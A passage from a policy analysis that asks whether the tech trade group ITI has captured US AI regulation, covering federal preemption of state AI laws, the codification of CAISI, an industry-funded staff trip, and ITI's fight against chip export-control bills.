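The argument is weakest for frontier models. Only a few very large companies train them, and Bullock found the transparency requirements in California, New York and Illinois "substantially identical". A company that writes one good safety framework has done most of what all three states require. The burden would grow if many states demanded different audits, so there is a reasonable case for a single auditing system. But smaller firms facing rules on hiring, privacy or chatbots have the best claim to relief, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in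 place.

ITI's second reply is that cooperation with the government already works. *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026) praised President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI security as "a constructive, pro-innovation step". The order called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models for offensive cyber capabilities before release. Flynn asked Congress to build on it by codifying CAISI and increasing its funding. He also warned that a rule on models would affect cloud companies' plans and, through them, the market for chips.

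Codifying CAISI would write it into law, so a later administration could not simply close it. This would improve safety, since the government needs people who can test models whatever rules it adopts. But a permanent testing center would not necessarily have the power to demand a model for testing or stop its release. Flynn's warning about side effects is a reason to draft rules carefully, and it applies to any federal or state rule that changes what developers do.

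Secrecy makes the voluntary approach harder to defend. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the administration has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models before release. Only the participating companies, including ITI members OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, know the details. Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are or what happens when a model does badly.

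The best evidence against the charge that ITI wants only voluntary standards is Oxman's praise for the June draft, which contained compulsory audits and penalties. That evidence is limited because the draft also contained much that ITI wanted. Besides preemption, it would have codified CAISI and renewed a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Flynn asked the Senate for both a week after the draft came out. Oxman may have welcomed the audits or merely tolerated them to get the rest.

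### The November floor and ITI's December framework

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaced the bar on state laws with "floor preemption", which would allow stricter state laws. In a release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised to publish the full text later, but it had not appeared by November 29.

The change gives the September signers the federal floor they asked for, but it denies ITI most of what it sought by complaining about fragmentation. States might pass fewer laws or copy the federal definitions once a good federal law existed, but they would not have to. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one does not pass by early January, its sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority.

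On December 7, ITI (2026) announced its own "Federal Frontier AI Safety Framework" for the new Congress and described it as "a unified regulatory approach". The word "regulatory" goes further than ITI's 2024 framework, which made none of its practices compulsory, but a regulatory approach can still rely on companies to vouch for themselves. "Unified" fits a federal standard that states cannot exceed better than a minimum they can add to, but it could mean either. ITI's headline and opening line therefore leave open whether a company that broke the rules would face a penalty and whether a state could set stricter ones.

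## Does ITI's record show industry capture?

Critics of technology lobbying often say the industry has "captured" AI policy, a more serious charge than saying it won an argument over one rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reserve the term for cases in which a regulated industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

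To prove capture, a critic has to define the public interest specifically enough for someone else to refute the definition. The critic then has to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence of a motive is not enough, and neither is evidence that a rule benefits the industry, because the benefit could be a coincidence or a side effect of a good rule. Carpenter and Moss admit that a standard this strict will miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are much more common.

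Early theorists such as the economist George Stigler worried mainly about companies that obtain extra regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss also describe "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. In one of their examples, which resembles the American dispute over AI, two federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. ITI's critics allege something similar, but ITI wants Congress, rather than an agency, to preempt state laws. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture, because voters get a say in it.

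Defining the public interest is the hardest step. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws a legislature has already passed as a stand-in for the public interest. That works fairly well in Europe, where the 2024 AI Act gives a baseline for judging later changes. Congress has passed no comparable AI law, so American critics have to supply their own standard. A reasonable one is that developers of the most capable models should have enforceable duties to prevent serious harm, at a cost proportionate to the danger.

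### Research on AI companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts were congressional staffers, academics, think tank employees and others, mostly in the United States. The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

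Experts cited agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews. Companies set the agenda when they influence which problems and solutions officials consider, for instance by warning that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or by asking for rules on particular uses of AI instead of on general models. ITI has made arguments of both kinds. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information, such as withholding details of training data, in nine.

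One interviewee, a congressional staffer, said that trade associations generally lobby against any rules on general-purpose AI. Another expert called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to a position that a whole industry seems to share. Two European interviewees suggested that larger companies have more control over an association's decisions.

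Even so, most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried that it might, and that weak rules or none would result. The sample was small, the researchers chose it partly for convenience, and it included nobody from a company that develops general-purpose models. The counts measure which channels experts considered important, not what companies achieved through them. The interviews took place before the fight over preemption.

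*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 27 known patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of large international AI events, which it used instead of interviews. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is decent evidence that companies use a technique, but much weaker evidence that the technique changed a law.

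Accusations of capture are an unreliable guide to whether capture has occurred. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* covers 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration. Interest groups that did not get what they wanted were more likely to call the process captured, even when everyone used the same definition.

ITI clearly put a large effort into AI lobbying, but lobbyist counts don't measure what it got in return. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* found that clients hired 3,410 lobbyists on AI-related issues in 2023, up from 1,552 in 2022. ITI had 33, the sixth-highest number, behind the Chamber of Commerce (81), Intuit, Microsoft, the Business Roundtable and Amazon. Corporations and their trade groups hired 85% of the total. These figures count a person once for each client, so there were only 2,136 individual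 lobbyists. They also include anyone who lobbied on related subjects such as self-driving cars, and tech companies and groups accounted for only a fifth of the lobbyists.

### The trip to Austin

In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit whose parent is ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Shaw (2026) reported the trip in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, for the investigative news site Sludge. The hosts included executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The guests included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released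 the draft Great American AI Act.

The trip almost certainly did not produce the draft, although the timing looks bad. The draft is 269 pages long, too long to have been written in four days, and Obernolte's and Trahan's offices are not among those Shaw singles out. Bullock describes months of intense negotiation between the two sponsors. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had persuaded her to support the bill.

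The trip could have had more influence on what happened afterward. Committee counsels can rewrite a bill or let it stall, and a party's AI task force can influence how the party's other members vote. Wei and colleagues heard that dinners and other social events are a normal part of AI lobbying. Safety groups and consumer advocates also meet congressional staff, but few could fly a dozen of them to another state. On preemption, however, the sponsors moved away from ITI's position after the trip. They narrowed the bar on state laws in July, and Trahan proposed dropping it in November.

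ITI did not hide the event, and the ITI Institute posted a photograph of it on X. Such visits are also defensible, because aides who write rules for chips and data centers should probably see some, and companies own most of them. But the guests heard from companies that Shaw says were lobbying to override state AI laws, and a balanced briefing would have included people who wanted to keep those laws. The trip is good evidence that ITI can buy access to the right people, but it would be evidence of capture only if someone could identify a decision that it changed.

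### The letter on the AI Safety Institute

On October 21, 2024, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) headed a list of more than 60 signers of a letter asking Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, into law by the end of the year. The signers included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice. SIIA, a software trade association that also signed, published the letter (SIIA, 2024).

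The signers wanted the institute to do research and to test AI systems before release. They did not ask Congress to let it demand a model, set binding limits or stop a release. They also warned that other countries might otherwise "write the rules for this powerful technology".

A suspicious reader could compare the letter to advice from 1892 that Carpenter and Moss discuss. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, told a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission. Olney reasoned that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". An institute that can test models but not act on the results might protect AI companies in the same way.

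Carpenter and Moss point out, though, that Olney's letter proves only what one interested lawyer expected the commission to do, not what it did. The case against ITI is weaker still, because a critic would need evidence that ITI supported the institute because it would be weak, and the 2024 letter contains none. The safety groups had no reason to want a weak institute, and they presumably signed because a government cannot regulate models well if it cannot test them. The proposal moved policy towards the public interest, compared with having no institute in law.

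ITI also has not always insisted on a body without enforcement powers. The June 2026 draft that Oxman praised would have let the renamed institute, CAISI, penalize developers, though it also offered ITI preemption. The 2024 request, which Congress did not grant, is consistent with both a sincere wish for better testing and a preference for testing over regulation, and ITI may well have had both motives.

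### Anthropic's departure over chip exports

In September 2026 ITI asked the House and Senate armed services committees to remove three export-control bills from the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Anthropic supported all three bills and left ITI because of the campaign, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would make the Commerce Department notify Congress, and allow time for review, before it licenses exports of sensitive chips to adversary nations. It would also write existing limits on the most advanced chips into law. ITI called the bill's 18-month period "an eternity", but accounts of that period differ. Axios calls it a review period, shortened from two years. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

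To catch smuggling, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. Both sides usually describe this as location tracking, but the House committee's text also counts "periodic on-site audits" as a mechanism (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict the sale of chipmaking machines to China.

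Flynn had explained many of ITI's objections to the Senate banking committee in June. He argued that Congress should not write technical limits into law for years at a time, because Commerce's export bureau can update them as chips improve. He said a tracking mandate would make foreign customers think Washington controlled American technology, at a time when Europeans already feared a US "kill switch". He also warned that foreign companies would take the sales American companies gave up. Foreign customers accounted for about three-quarters of the US chip industry's sales in 2023, and companies spend much of that revenue on research at home.

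The argument about foreign competitors fits poorly with ITI's opposition to the MATCH Act. Flynn complained that companies in allied countries were selling chipmaking equipment to China under looser rules, and asked for joint controls with those countries. The MATCH Act has the same aim. ITI may object to its method, which is to pressure allies instead of negotiating with them.

Supporters of the bills reply that the current controls are too easy to evade and reverse. FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, says China is closing the gap through smuggling, remote access to cloud computing and other means. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* adds that advanced chips matter for intelligence, cyberwarfare and weapons. ARI, ITI's partner in 2024, opposed ITI's position this time, and Rocco welcomed the bills on ARI's behalf in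 *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. The bills also had broad support in Congress. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs them, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0.

ITI appears to be losing on the chip bills. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the committee that heard Flynn's testimony, endorsed them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported a day later that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the defense bill, and that congressional leaders might release the text within days. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

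ITI's spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic had left because of the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership", and that the membership was "aligned". That consensus was evidently not unanimous. A member that strongly disagrees can either stay and let ITI lobby in its name or leave, and each departure makes the remaining members look more united. Lawmakers who hear that an industry agrees should therefore ask which companies dissented and which would lose money. Nvidia, an ITI member, sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want to buy them, so both companies have a commercial interest in the bills.

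This episode gives the clearest evidence of intent and action of the three, because ITI tried to remove binding rules from a bill that was likely to pass. But people disagree about what serves the public interest, and Flynn's warnings about lost sales and wary allies could prove right. More importantly, policy has so far moved against ITI. The cut from two years to 18 months would have helped chipmakers, but Axios does not report who obtained it.

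### Whether strict safety rules favor large companies

Some opponents of AI regulation say the real danger of capture comes from companies that support regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The argument draws on Stigler's theory of capture. Suppose a yearly safety audit costs $2 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily afford it, while a start-up with $5 million might have to close or sell itself to the larger company.

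*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials know less about AI than the companies do, so they ask for expert advice, and the dominant companies that supply it have their own interests. Lawmakers who rush to protect the public could therefore end up with rules that those companies largely wrote.

The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. Its greater concern is that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and health care companies, might use a regulator to protect themselves. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed AI rules as a way to affect competition. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter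 when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought AI companies were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not found a successful business, a reason that no longer holds.

Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds, for example, would spare start-ups the cost of an outside audit. The danger is greater for mid-sized companies just above the thresholds, and when rules copy what the leading companies already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. ARI's proposal to base federal standards on the best industry practice carries some of this risk, although it would also raise the standard of safety.

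Sacks's accusation has to meet the same standard of proof as the charge against ITI. Carpenter and Moss describe an economist's observation that large companies stopped asking for changes to a federal cotton dust standard once they had complied with it. The economist concluded that they valued the standard as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the companies stopped asking. Likewise, Anthropic's support for safety laws could reflect a commercial strategy, a sincere belief about the risks, or both. The theory that companies support rules to keep out competitors also barely applies to ITI, which has mostly asked for fewer and lighter rules.

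### Expertise, disclosure and hypocrisy

ITI's defenders can make a good case that its lobbying is a legitimate part of lawmaking. Officials need information that companies have about their systems, and a badly informed legislature could write a rule that is technically impossible to follow. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. One of their interviewees argued that companies may want lawmakers to have technical staff because badly designed rules are bad for business.

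But expert advice often comes with advocacy. The former congressional staffer recalled that former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange gave Congress both real expertise and points that suited the exchange. An aide without technical training may struggle to tell the two apart. Disclosure helps because the public can see who paid for the advice, but it does not reveal what ITI told an official in private.

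Public Citizen thinks the industry's warnings about AI contradict its lobbying. Before the 2026 midterm elections, dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, said in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks by AI. They asked governments to pay for cyber defense and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. In Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, Public Citizen's J.B. Branch replied that if the threat is serious enough to need urgent government action, it also needs binding rules and independent oversight.

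Branch criticized the companies and did not mention ITI. The argument about binding rules is strong, because companies that ask the public to pay for protection against a danger have little justification for refusing duties to reduce it. The charge of hypocrisy is less fair to some signers than to others. Anthropic, for example, had already split from OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation, according to Axios. Even if a company was hypocritical, that would not show that it changed a law.

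To reduce the government's dependence on industry advice, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research, stronger ethics and transparency rules, and better access for civil society groups. ITI has asked for a larger CAISI budget, which would help build the government's technical expertise.
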